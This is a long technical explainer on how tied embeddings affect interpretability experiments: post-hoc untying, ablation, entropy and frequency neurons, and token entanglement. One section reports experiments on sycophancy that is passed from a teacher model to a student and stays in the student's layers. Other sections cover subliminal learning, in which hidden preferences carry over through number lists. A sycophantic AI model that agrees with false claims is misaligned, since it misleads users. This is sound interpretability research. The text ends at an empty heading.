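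## How can the output role be edited alone in a tied model?

A tied model stores one matrix for both the input lookup and the unembedding, but the two uses don't have to share storage. In post-hoc untying, a researcher gives each use its own copy of the matrix after training and can then edit either copy alone. The model makes the same predictions as before until one copy changes.

Copying the tied matrix lets a researcher edit the input and output matrices separately, but an edit to the residual stream can still affect both roles. The copied rows e_t and u_t are still equal, so projecting û out of the stream before the first layer also removes the input vector of t. Removing û from every row of the output copy ablates it in the output role only. If the gains are equal, this gives the same logits as projecting û out of the final residual stream with the scale r held fixed.

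### Making and checking the copy

1. Run the original model on some prompts and save the logits.
2. Copy the shared matrix, register the copies as separate parameters, and set tie_word_embeddings to false.
3. Run the same prompts again. The logits should be identical, apart from any rounding error.
4. Change one number in the output copy, check that the input copy hasn't changed, and restore the number.
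5. Make the real edit to one copy.

Step 4 is necessary because the logits also stay the same if the link was never broken. Comparing the values of the two matrices doesn't help either, because one matrix in memory can appear under two names. In *Are there two identical embedding tensors, even though embeddings are shared?* on Hugging Face, the user graefics was puzzled to find two identical matrices in a SmolLM model with tied embeddings. To avoid this problem, a function in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.shared.tied_weights* compares the memory addresses of the two matrices instead of their contents.

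LLM Compressor, a library for shrinking models, has a function for step 2. According to vLLM's *llmcompressor.utils*, it clones the input and output embedding weights and updates the configuration. It also deletes each old weight before registering the clone. Otherwise, if the weights have been moved out of GPU memory, the clone could be written back into the old shared storage. The embeddings would then stay tied, and saving the model would drop one of them.

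Two further checks are that deleting row t of the output copy should change only the logit of token t, and deleting row t of the input copy should change nothing on prompts without t.

In Gemma, the researcher should replace only the weights inside the input lookup, because replacing the whole component would also remove its √d scaling. Step 3 would reveal this mistake.

For GPT-2 Small, the second copy adds about 39 million parameters to the model's 124 million. A quick test doesn't need a copy. Setting the input vector to zero wherever t occurs has the same effect as deleting t's input row. If the output layer has no bias, setting t's logit to zero has the same effect as deleting its output row.

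### Links that return on saving or loading

A model that has been untied in memory can become tied again when the researcher saves and reloads it. Version 5.4.0 of Hugging Face's Transformers library makes this more likely, because it now ties the weights even if the saved file contains both matrices (release notes, *New Model additions*). The title of the underlying code change refers to files in which the two matrices are equal, as they are in a model that someone has untied but not yet edited.

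If the input and output copies differ, tying them again can change the experiment without warning. *Fix weights by putting the right value in `lm_head.weight`*, by the developer sgugger, describes tied models whose files contained two different matrices, probably because of a conversion bug. The software used to load both and then overwrite the output matrix with the input matrix, so nobody noticed the error. After the software began tying the weights before loading, it could keep the output matrix instead, and the models stopped generating text properly.

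If a researcher has edited the output copy, the first behaviour would undo the ablation, and the researcher might conclude that the direction doesn't matter. The second would apply the edit to the input as well, which untying was meant to prevent.

NVIDIA explains that Hugging Face normally follows the top-level configuration setting, but some models that handle images or audio keep the setting in a nested configuration for the text part. The vLLM function changes only the top-level setting. NVIDIA's library also has a function that restores a missing tie, first with Hugging Face's method and then by direct assignment.

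The safest approach is to save the edit as a short script and apply it each time the original model is loaded. If the edited model has to be saved, the researcher should repeat the checks after reloading it.

### Folded and centred matrices

Interpretability software can change the matrices before the researcher edits them. Until version 3, TransformerLens folded the normalization gain into the unembedding and centred the weights by default. Its new loader keeps the original weights unless the researcher switches on a compatibility mode. The same ablation code can therefore edit different matrices in different versions of the library. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that this processing changes the weights in place, shouldn't be run twice, and can be undone only by reloading the model.

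Researchers who write their own processing code should untie the matrices before folding in the gain. If the gain is g = (1, 3) and the shared row for a token is (1, 1), folding the gain into the shared matrix changes the row to (1, 3) for both input and output. The output would be correct once the separate gain was removed, but the first layer would receive (1, 3) instead of (1, 1) as the token's input vector.

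According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, centring the unembedding changes the logits but not the log-probabilities. The test in step 3 should therefore compare log-probabilities if only one model has been processed this way.

Deleting an output row also leads to different predictions after centring, even though centring alone doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 10 and the average logit is 4. Deleting the original row lowers the logit of "cat" by 10, to 4 below the average. After centring, its logit is 6 and the average is 0, so deleting the row lowers it by only 6, to the average.

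LayerNorm's bias causes a similar problem. In the original GPT-2, deleting u_t also removes the constant u_t · b from the logit. Folding moves this constant into a separate output bias, so deleting u_t no longer removes it. Studies that compare models should therefore process them all the same way before editing any rows.

### The four-arm experiment

With two copies, a researcher can test each role separately and both together. No published study appears to have done this for output directions, so the design below is based on reasoning and its numbers are invented. The numbers are the drop in the log-probability of "cat" in a text that has already mentioned a cat.

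| Arm | Output copy | Input copy | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | original | original | 0 |
| Output only | edited | original | 2.0 |
| Input only | original | edited | 0.9 |
| Both | edited | edited | 2.4 |

The last arm should match the result of editing the shared matrix before untying it. If it doesn't, there is probably an error in the software or the processing.

The interaction is the effect of both edits minus the sum of their separate effects:

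2.4 − (2.0 + 0.9) = −0.5

The joint edit does less damage than the two separate edits added together, so there is no single correct way to divide the 2.4 between the roles. The output edit accounts for 2.0 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes after the input edit, so its share is between 63% and 83%.

An ordinary ablation of the shared row would give only the 2.4. Deleting the output row in an untied model corresponds to the output-only arm, so the result to compare it with is 2.0.

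#### Why a negative interaction is often forced

A negative interaction might seem to show that the model has a learned mechanism connecting the two roles, but deleting an output row can produce one by itself. This is easiest to see with log-odds, the logarithm of p_t / (1 − p_t). They equal z_t − L, where L combines the logits of all other tokens:

L = log Σ_{s≠t} exp(z_s)

Deleting the output row sets z_t to zero and leaves L unchanged. The input edit changes z_t to z_t′ and L to L′. The log-odds then fall by these amounts:

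- Output only: z_t
- Input only: (z_t − z_t′) + (L′ − L)
- Both: z_t + (L′ − L)

The interaction is therefore −(z_t − z_t′). Once the output row is removed, the token's own logit is always zero, so the input edit can no longer lower it and can only raise the logits of competing tokens.

For a token that is unlikely in all four arms, changes in log-probability and log-odds are almost equal. If the edits in the example delete rows, the interaction of −0.5 means that the input edit alone lowered the logit of "cat" by 0.5. The other 0.4 of the input edit's effect came from higher logits for other tokens. Any model would show this interaction if editing the input lowered the token's logit. If the researcher shrinks the output row by a fraction c instead of deleting it, the interaction is c times as large.

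Log-probabilities can also create an interaction when the token is likely. Suppose "cat" starts with a probability of 0.95, or log-odds of 3, and each edit lowers the log-odds by 3. Together they lower them by 6, so there is no interaction in log-odds. But the log-probability falls by 0.64 after either edit alone and by 3.00 after both, which gives an interaction of 1.71. Both measures are worth reporting.

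#### Choosing the text

Every arm should use the same fixed text. If each edited model generates its own text, the output edit changes how often the model writes "cat", and so how often the input edit has any effect.

The effect of editing the input copy also depends on the prompt. Deleting the input row for "cat" has no effect on a prompt that doesn't contain the word, so the input-only fall is zero and the joint fall equals the output-only fall. Removing the whole direction from the input copy can still affect such a prompt if it contains a similar word, such as "kitten". Running prompts with "cat", with only similar words, and with neither would show how much of the input effect comes from each source.

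### The mirror control for untied models

Conversely, a researcher can make an untied model lose what a tied one loses by ablating e_t and u_t together. This control is also a design suggestion, with no published test.

Suppose deleting the output row in an untied model lowers the log-probability by 1.9, and deleting both the input and output rows lowers it by 2.3. In a tied model, suppose deleting the shared vector from the output role alone lowers it by 2.0, and deleting it from both roles lowers it by 2.4. The models would then differ by only 0.1 when the same roles are deleted in each. The usual comparison would instead set 1.9 against 2.4, making the tied model appear to rely more on its output direction, but 0.4 of that 0.5 difference would come from the lost input vector.

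The mirror control works best with row deletion, which removes one token's input vector and one token's output vector in either kind of model. Projection is harder to match. In a tied model, it removes one direction that serves both roles, but in an untied model it removes two directions, e_t and u_t, which are usually almost perpendicular. A fair placebo for the untied model therefore removes two random directions. If e_t and u_t aren't exactly perpendicular, subtracting them one after the other can leave a small component behind. Removing the plane that contains both avoids this.

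Projecting e_t out at every layer of an untied model may also remove too much, because later layers can use that direction for something unrelated to predicting t. Removing e_t only from the input matrix, while projecting u_t out of the residual stream, avoids this problem. But neither control exactly matches full projection in a tied model, which removes both the input vector and anything later layers write along the same direction. Running both controls would show whether the choice between them affects the results.

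### Transplanting the output matrix

Madl used post-hoc untying in an experiment on sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's factual claims whether or not they are true. Madl fine-tuned a teacher model to agree, then trained a student to imitate the teacher's predictions. The student's training loss excluded words that directly express agreement or correction, such as "yes" and "wrong", but the student still became sycophantic. Madl wanted to know whether the change was in the layers or the output matrix.

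One approach is to train only the layers or only the output matrix and see whether the student still learns the behaviour. In Gemma 3 1B, training only the layers transferred 66% of the teacher's effect, compared with 8% for training only the output matrix, or 21% with more training steps. But the output matrix might be less able to learn the behaviour on its own.

The transplant avoids this problem because it involves no further training. Madl untied the output matrix of a finished student, reset the input embeddings to those of the base model, and recombined the layers and output matrices of the two models. The score below is the increase in the model's preference for agreeing with false claims, minus the increase for true ones.

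| Layers | Output matrix | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| student | base | +4.1 | +12.8 |
| base | student | about 0 | about 0 |

The student's layers combined with the base model's output matrix were about as sycophantic as the complete student. The results held across three training runs for each model. The input embeddings also came from the base model, so the sycophancy didn't require the changes that training had made to the shared matrix, either for input or for output.

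As a control, to check that the method could detect a change in the output matrix, Madl wrote a preference for one token directly into that matrix in a Pythia model. The edited matrix gave the token a probability of 1.00 when combined with the base model's layers, while the edited model's layers gave it about 0.0001 when combined with the base output matrix. This result supports the logic of the transplant, but it doesn't test the untying step because Pythia was untied from the start.

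The transplant shows which part contains the changes from training, but it doesn't show which parts the behaviour depends on, because the base output matrix still turns the student's internal vectors into words. A token preference that a student learned by imitation also stayed with the layers, although Madl's other experiments show that it depends on the geometry of the output matrix. Swapping in another complete output matrix with similar geometry can't reveal that dependence, but ablating a row or direction can.

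Madl writes that the tied matrix in Qwen3.5-0.8B ruled out editing an output row alone in one experiment. The same untying step would also have allowed that edit.

### The limits of untying after training

Post-hoc untying separates the two roles during a test, but both roles shaped every row of the matrix during training, and the output copy keeps those values. The output-only fall of 2.0 therefore measures how much this tied model relies on the row for output. It doesn't predict the result for a model trained with separate matrices from the start.

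The layers also adapted to the shared matrix during training. If some of GPT-2's attention heads do counter its built-in preference for repeating tokens, as McDougall and colleagues speculated, they will keep doing so after someone copies the matrix to untie the model. A model trained without tying might have developed weaker heads of this kind or used them differently.

Training the model further after untying doesn't produce the model that untied training from the start would have produced. The two copies of the matrix diverge from values that tying helped determine, and the new training can change the layers too. If a study needs fine-tuning after an edit, it should give an unedited untied copy the same training to separate the effects of the edit from those of the extra training. Measuring the effect of tying itself requires a matched pair of models, one tied and the other untied from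 the first training step.

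## Do neurons that act through the unembedding recur in tied and untied models?

Ablating an output direction removes something that the unembedding responds to, but some neurons act through directions that the unembedding almost ignores. These neurons occur in both tied and untied models, so researchers can use them to check how much tying matters to a learned mechanism.

A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward part. It computes a number n, its activation, from the residual stream and adds n·w to the stream, where w is its learned output vector. Neurons in the last layer are the easiest to study because only the final normalization and U come after them, so ablating one affects only those two steps.

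### Entropy neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model that had some of the largest weights in the model but the most uniform effect on the logits of all the neurons. The neuron seemed almost useless, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, but training had kept its weights large even though weight decay penalizes large weights. Raising the neuron's activation sharply increased the normalization scale r and made the model's predictions less certain, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability.

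Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, so the first has a probability of 0.98. A neuron then adds a vector that is at right angles to h and √3 times as long, which doubles both the total length and r. If U maps the new vector to zero, the logits become 2 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 0.88. The order of the tokens stays the same. The neuron has this effect only by changing r, whereas the change in r was a side effect in the ablation of an output direction.

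In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation with the fixed-scale comparison described earlier. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average, which is called mean ablation, and measured the average absolute change in the loss with r free to change (D_free) and with r held fixed (D_fixed). The share of the effect that passes through the scale is

1 − D_fixed / D_free

They also calculated the singular values of U. GPT-2 Small has 768 of them, and they drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755. This leaves about a dozen directions that U almost ignores, its effective null space. If the columns of N are these directions, the fraction of a neuron's output vector that lies in the null space is

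ρ = ‖Nᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

With 12 directions, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into the null space, and the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect through the scale.

One of these neurons seems to act as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 Small is right, but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which makes the next token easy to predict. When they kept the neuron from becoming more active than usual during the copy, the entropy fell by up to 70%.

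Baroni and colleagues provided further causal evidence by fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium to work with constant normalization scales. Ablating its three strongest entropy neurons then no longer affected the loss. In a control model fine-tuned with normalization intact, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Both experiments used tied models, so they confirm the mechanism but don't show whether tying contributes to it.

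### Does tying affect their strength?

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families. The table groups six of their models by whether the embeddings are tied and by the approximate share of the entropy neurons' effect that passes through the scale.

| Embeddings | About 80% | 30–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2B |
| Untied | LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B |

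Both the tied and untied groups contain strong and weak cases, so tying alone doesn't explain the strength of these neurons. Tying could still have a smaller effect that is hard to isolate, because the models also differ in size, training data and architecture.

Dropout may be another cause. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix of the version with dropout had lower singular values, especially the smallest ten or so, and therefore a more pronounced null space. They suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons, but they compared only the matrices, not the strength of the neurons. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for two models that differ only in tying.

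*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in newer models. It used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the prompt ("Italy"), from memory ("France"), or with something else. The paper measured how often mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed the type of answer, and compared this with the effect of ablating 100 random sets of neurons.

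| Model | Embeddings | Size of null space | Answers changed | Percentile among random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | tied | 40 of 768 (5.2%) | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | untied | 48 of 2,048 (2.3%) | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | untied | 48 of 2,048 (2.3%) | 1.0% | 99 |
| Mistral-7B | untied | 96 of 4,096 (2.3%) | 0.5% | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B | untied | 96 of 4,096 (2.3%) | 0.5% | 99 |

GPT-2's result is within the range of the untied models. All the changes are small, but they depend heavily on the value that replaces the activation. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activation with an unusually high value instead of the average changed 99.5% of the answers.

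The table is doubtful evidence that tying enlarges the null space. Tighidet and colleagues say they placed the boundary at a sharp drop in the singular values, but all four untied models have exactly the same percentage, which looks more like the result of a fixed rule. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 40 directions, about three times as many as lie beyond the drop that Stolfo and colleagues reported.

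Large weights aren't a reliable sign of an entropy neuron either. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons had shorter output vectors than other neurons, so a search for the long vectors found in GPT-2 could miss them.

### What tying adds to the null space

Although tying doesn't determine how strong entropy neurons are, it does constrain the directions they use. Let v be a direction of length one that belongs to a singular value σ of U. Then

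Σ_t (u_t · v)² = σ²

In a tied model u_t = e_t, so the input embeddings obey the same equation. If σ is close to zero, U maps v almost to zero, and no token's input embedding has more than a tiny component along v.

An untied model doesn't have this constraint. Suppose three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−3, 0) and the input vectors (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, −1). The second coordinate has no effect on U's output, but it initially contains all of the model's information about its input token.

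The final gain and centring weaken the constraint. Folding the gain g into U first changes the empty direction from v to g ⊙ v. If the average row is also subtracted, U maps to zero any direction along which all tokens have the same component, even a large one. The input embeddings then share an offset along v, as the rows of GPT-Neo 125M's matrix do, but v still doesn't distinguish tokens. GPT-2's position vectors can also have components in the null space, because the equation covers only token embeddings.

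Cancedda (2024) found in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that the two sets of ignored directions differ in the untied LLaMA2 models. He called a direction "U-dark" if its singular value is among the smallest 5% for U, and "E-dark" if the same is true for E. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the first feed-forward part writes mostly into E-dark directions that U responds to.

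Attention heads with nothing useful to retrieve often attend to the first token, which is called an attention sink. Cancedda also found that the vector that makes the first token a sink is U-dark in all three LLaMA2 models he studied. It is also E-dark in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but not in the one with 70 billion. In a tied model, a vector could not be U-dark without being E-dark, apart from the effects of gain and centring.

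Projecting out the null space of U leaves the input vectors almost intact in a tied model, but may damage them in an untied one. By contrast, fully projecting out output directions does more damage to the input vectors of a tied model. In either kind of model, projecting out the null space could also remove attention sinks, so a large drop in performance wouldn't show that the model depends on its entropy neurons.

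### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives little information about the next token, a sensible guess is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons, which they called token frequency neurons, that move a model's predictions towards or away from this distribution.

To find them, they took the logarithm of every token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a list f with one number per token. They then ablated a neuron, changing the logits from z to z′, and restored only the part of the logits along f:

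z̃ = z′ + [(z − z′) · f / ‖f‖²] f

If this correction undoes much of the change in the loss, the neuron acts largely by shifting each logit in proportion to the token's log frequency.

Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, which are untied, and in GPT-2 Small, which is tied. In Pythia 1B, ablating them changed the distance between the model's predictions and the frequency distribution about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons had a much larger effect than ablating these neurons. Tying might contribute to this difference, but the comparison is less reliable because the token frequencies came from different kinds of sources. Stolfo and colleagues used the real training data for Pythia, but estimated GPT-2's frequencies from OpenWebText because its training data isn't public.

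One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens. This moves predictions towards the frequency distribution because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The sign of a neuron's effect on common tokens therefore isn't enough to determine whether it brings predictions closer to that distribution.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced the frequency effect to U itself. They used linear regression to find a vector d for which

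u_t · d ≈ log(frequency of t) + constant

A single vector fits well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia, which include both tied and untied models. In Pythia, the fit is poor at the start of training and improves greatly within a few hundred steps, so the direction is learned. Liu, Arora and colleagues argue that frequency neurons are only one way to write along d, and that an attention head could also do it.

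To test the direction's effect, they changed the component along d just before the unembedding. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reducing it to 65% of its original size led to 14.3% fewer errors on a set of school mathematics problems. Changes of the same size along a random direction only made the model worse. All nine models they tried improved at their best setting, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. Both are tied, as are many small Llama and Gemma models, so this is weak evidence about the effect of tying.

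Tying would matter if a researcher removed d at every layer instead. In a tied model, e_t · d also rises with the token's log frequency, apart from the gain, so removing d would erase frequency information from the input embeddings as well as from the predictions. An untied model's input embeddings needn't encode frequency along d, so the same edit could do less damage.

### Universal neurons and training seeds

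A random seed sets a model's starting values, and two models that differ only in their seed can learn different neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens to compare five GPT-2 models with different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged these correlations. They subtracted the same average for random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

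By this measure, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 Small, 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. These figures don't establish that tying makes neurons more universal. GPT-2 Small, which is tied, has a higher share than Pythia-160M, which is untied and similar in size, but GPT-2 Medium is also tied and its share is almost the same as Pythia's. The difference between the two GPT-2 sizes may be due to the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the subtracted baseline could grow faster with model size than the real correlations do.

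*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so they contribute to the models' performance.

Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers act on specific groups of tokens. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a group, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and suppression neurons lower them. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end.

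Tying could distort this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues identified the neurons by comparing their output vectors with the rows of U, which in a tied model are also the input embeddings. A neuron that represents a token the model has read could therefore look like one that predicts it. To rule this out, they repeated the analysis on five untied Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the pattern was largely the same. The pattern can therefore arise without tying, even though Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in other ways. If the pattern had been missing from Pythia, those other differences would have made it hard to tell whether tying was the reason.

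Using more GPT-2 seeds couldn't have replaced this check. A pattern that recurs across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of the starting values, but if all the models are tied, tying may have produced it. For example, without the final normalization, every tied model gives each token a non-negative direct-path score for following itself, so finding this in a hundred seeds would not be evidence of anything learned. Tying clearly doesn't force a model to learn a particular set of neurons, though, since at least 95% of the neurons in these GPT-2 models didn't meet the threshold for universality across seeds.

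## Do token preferences carried by output geometry recur across models?

Tokens are easier to match across models than neurons, because a neuron in one model has no natural counterpart in another. "Seven" has an output row in most language models, and the closest rows tend to belong to other number words. If a preference for "seven" can spread through these neighbouring rows, it could do so in both tied and untied models.

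### Token entanglement

Two tokens are entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. This is unsurprising for "cat" and "cats", but *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed that tokens with no obvious connection, such as "owl" and "087", can also be entangled. The paper's explanation is that a vocabulary has many more tokens than the output rows have dimensions, so the rows can't all be at right angles to each other.

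The lack of space forces only a little overlap, however. If every row has length one, the average squared cosine between two different rows is at least

(V − d) / (d (V − 1))

which is close to 1/d for a large vocabulary. To see why, add up the squared dot products of all pairs, including each row with itself. The total equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of UᵀU. These d eigenvalues add up to V, so their squares add up to at least V²/d. Removing the V products of rows with themselves and averaging the rest gives the formula.

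For Pythia-410M, which has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 dimensions, the forced overlap corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.03. A push that raises one logit by 10 would move a typical other logit up or down by about 0.3. The limit is the same for tied and untied models. It doesn't determine which tokens overlap, so a strong link between two particular tokens has to come from training.

Zur and colleagues wanted to explain subliminal learning, which Cloud and others reported in 2025. In a typical experiment, a teacher model with a prompt to love owls writes lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists then starts to prefer owls, although the lists never mention them. Zur and colleagues suggest that this happens in three steps:

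1. The prompt raises the probability of "owl" in the teacher, and with it the probability of "087".
2. "087" therefore appears more often in the teacher's lists.
3. The student learns to predict "087" more often, which also raises "owl".

"It's Owl in the Numbers" looked for entangled numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an untied model, by prompting it to love an animal and checking which number had the highest probability as its answer. In the reverse direction, prompting the model to love the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's number lists than in those of other animals in the data from the original subliminal learning study.

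If rare tokens carry the preference, removing them from the lists should stop the transfer. Zur and colleagues kept a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens seem to explain only part of the effect.

### Does overlap explain the owl effect?

None of these tests measured the overlap between u_owl and u_087. The prompting test is also indirect, because "087" is in the prompt, where the model reads its input vector, whereas the proposed overlap is between output vectors. In an untied model, e_087 and u_087 can be unrelated, so the layers would have to convert one into the other, for example with an attention head that copies "087" to the answer position. In a tied model, e_087 overlaps with u_owl from the start, apart from the effects of the final normalization. A more direct test would be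 to have the model repeat "owl" and check whether "087" becomes more likely than other numbers at that position.

Chauhan (2025), in *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, compared the cosines with the size of the prompting effect across 56 animals and found a correlation of only 0.069. Each animal was paired with a number chosen because it worked well, which may have left too little variation for a strong correlation.

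Overlap isn't sufficient for the effect either. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The entries of the two output matrices have a correlation of 0.979, but number prompts raised the animal's probability for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-trained model and only 1 of 20 in the base model.

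Llama-3.2-1B has tied embeddings, so its two versions also have nearly the same input vectors. The difference therefore probably comes from the layers. Chauhan and Shah point out that the base model may not treat "you love 087" as an instruction. They suggest testing a neutral prompt such as "the number is 087" to distinguish a general failure to follow instructions from something specific to preferences, but didn't run that test.

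They also found that the effect appeared for 52 of 56 animals when measured by the ratio of the probability after the prompt to the probability before it, but for 41 when measured by the difference. Ratios can make small changes in the probability of rare words look large. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 is a hundredfold increase, but the model still almost never produces the word.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the transfer doesn't need global token entanglement and depends instead on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would produce different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the student's training removed most of the transfer. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to produce the transfer, so the output matrix doesn't need to change. Cloud and others had also found that rearranging the numbers greatly reduced the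 transfer, which is hard to explain if only the frequency of each number matters.

Subliminal learning itself doesn't follow the division between tied and untied models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B (untied) and Gemma 3 4B (tied), but not in Llama 3.1 (untied). They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen matrix. They applied it only to the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the embeddings stayed fixed in all three models.

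The effect depended heavily on the training setup. A preference for cats transferred best to Qwen at LoRA rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, where the rank determines how many independent directions the LoRA correction can use. Full fine-tuning removed the effect. The effect also depended on the test prompt. At rank 32, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A comparison that uses one rank and one prompt could therefore find a difference between two models that is unrelated to their embeddings.

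Output geometry and divergence tokens can both affect transfer in the same experiment. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) studied preferences for particular answer letters in multiple-choice questions and found that they transferred in seven of eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the geometry of the output rows predicted which letters transferred most strongly, but leaving out the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, which was within noise. The geometric analysis covered only this model, which has untied embeddings.

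### Learning a token that the loss leaves out

Madl tested the role of overlap more directly. The teacher was a pretrained model fine-tuned to favour one token t, such as "seven". The student started from the same pretrained model and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on strings of random tokens. The training loss left out t for both models, so it never directly rewarded the student for predicting t. Madl then measured how much probability the student gave t on neutral prompts.

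In Pythia-410M, which has untied embeddings, this probability rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 across five teacher seeds (range 0.49 to 0.57). In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has tied embeddings, it reached an average of 0.62 across three seeds (range 0.56 to 0.74).

The gradient explains how a token can rise without being part of the loss. Let q_s and p_s be the teacher's and student's probabilities for each remaining token s, rescaled to add up to one. A small step that reduces the loss would move the normalized final vector along

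Σ_{s≠t} (q_s − p_s) u_s

and so change the logit of t in proportion to

Σ_{s≠t} (q_s − p_s) (u_s · u_t)

This is only approximate, because training updates the weights that produce the vector, not the vector directly. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives extra probability to "six", "eight" and "nine", whose rows overlap with u_seven. As the student learns these, "seven" rises too, and the loss has no term to push it back down. This argument does not depend on whether the embeddings are tied.

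In Pythia-410M, movement of the final vector along a single direction explained 99.5% of the variation in logit changes across the vocabulary. Freezing the output matrix during training left the transfer intact at 0.54, so the student didn't need to learn new output rows. Madl then tried to block the transfer in several ways, including the row edit described earlier.

| Intervention in Pythia-410M | Probability of t afterwards |
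|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| Make u_t orthogonal to its neighbours' rows | below 0.001 |
| Make u_t orthogonal to a random subspace of the same dimension | about 0.5 |
| Also leave the 5 nearest neighbours out of the loss | 0.33 |
| Also leave the 20 nearest neighbours out | 0.21 |
| Also leave the 100 nearest neighbours out | 0.03 |
| Leave out equally many random tokens of similar frequency instead | 0.49 |

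The collapse after the orthogonal edit occurred for all five teacher seeds and eight tokens. A student trained directly to predict t still gave t a probability of 0.93 after the edit, so the edit didn't make the token impossible to produce.

Removing a random subspace is a weak placebo, though, because it hardly shortens the row. In Pythia-410M, for example, a random 40-dimensional subspace contains on average only 40/1,024, or about 4%, of a row's squared length, while the subspace spanned by the neighbours' rows can contain much more. A stricter placebo would shorten the row as much as removing the neighbours' subspace does, but without removing the overlap.

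Two other experiments make it unlikely that the shorter row explains the result. In the first, Madl trained one student and then replaced t's output row with various substitutes. An unrelated token's row produced no transfer, even though it had not been shortened. Across 27 rows, the logit increase was larger for rows closer to the average direction of t's neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This test relies on Pythia's separate input and output matrices and would require post-hoc untying in a tied model.

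The second experiment edits no rows, so it works equally well in tied and untied models. Madl trained students on the base model's own predictions instead of a special teacher's, with extra probability added to t's nearest neighbours. In Pythia-410M, adding 0.2 in total raised the probability of t to 0.07, and adding 0.4 raised it to 0.13. Adding the same amount to random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.0002 or less. Across Pythia-410M, Qwen3.5-0.8B and a third model, RedPajama-3B, adding probability to the neighbours raised t's probability to between 0.06 and 0.16, while adding it to random tokens left t below 0.0005. This is the best evidence that the effect occurs in both tied and untied models.

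The transfer also works between separately trained models. A Pythia-410M student from a different training run acquired the preference as fully as one that shared its starting weights with the teacher. A token's 40 nearest neighbours in the two runs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.66, which means roughly 32 of the 40 were the same. Training on similar text evidently produces similar neighbourhoods, which is why a token preference can recur even when the matrices differ.

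To test whether overlap also matters for lists of numbers, Madl trained teachers to favour a digit and left that digit out of the student's loss. In Pythia-410M, the digit's probability rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, and making the digit's row orthogonal to the rows of other numbers removed the effect. Qwen3.5-0.8B gave similar results. Overlap can therefore contribute to transfer through number lists, but the effect is small, and divergence tokens may account for most of the transfer in the owl experiments.

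More complex behaviour may not depend on a token's neighbours. When Madl left words of agreement and their neighbours out of the loss, the transfer of sycophancy fell only from 63% to 59% of the teacher's effect. This fits the transplant result, in which sycophancy stayed with the layers.

### How did the edit work in a tied model?

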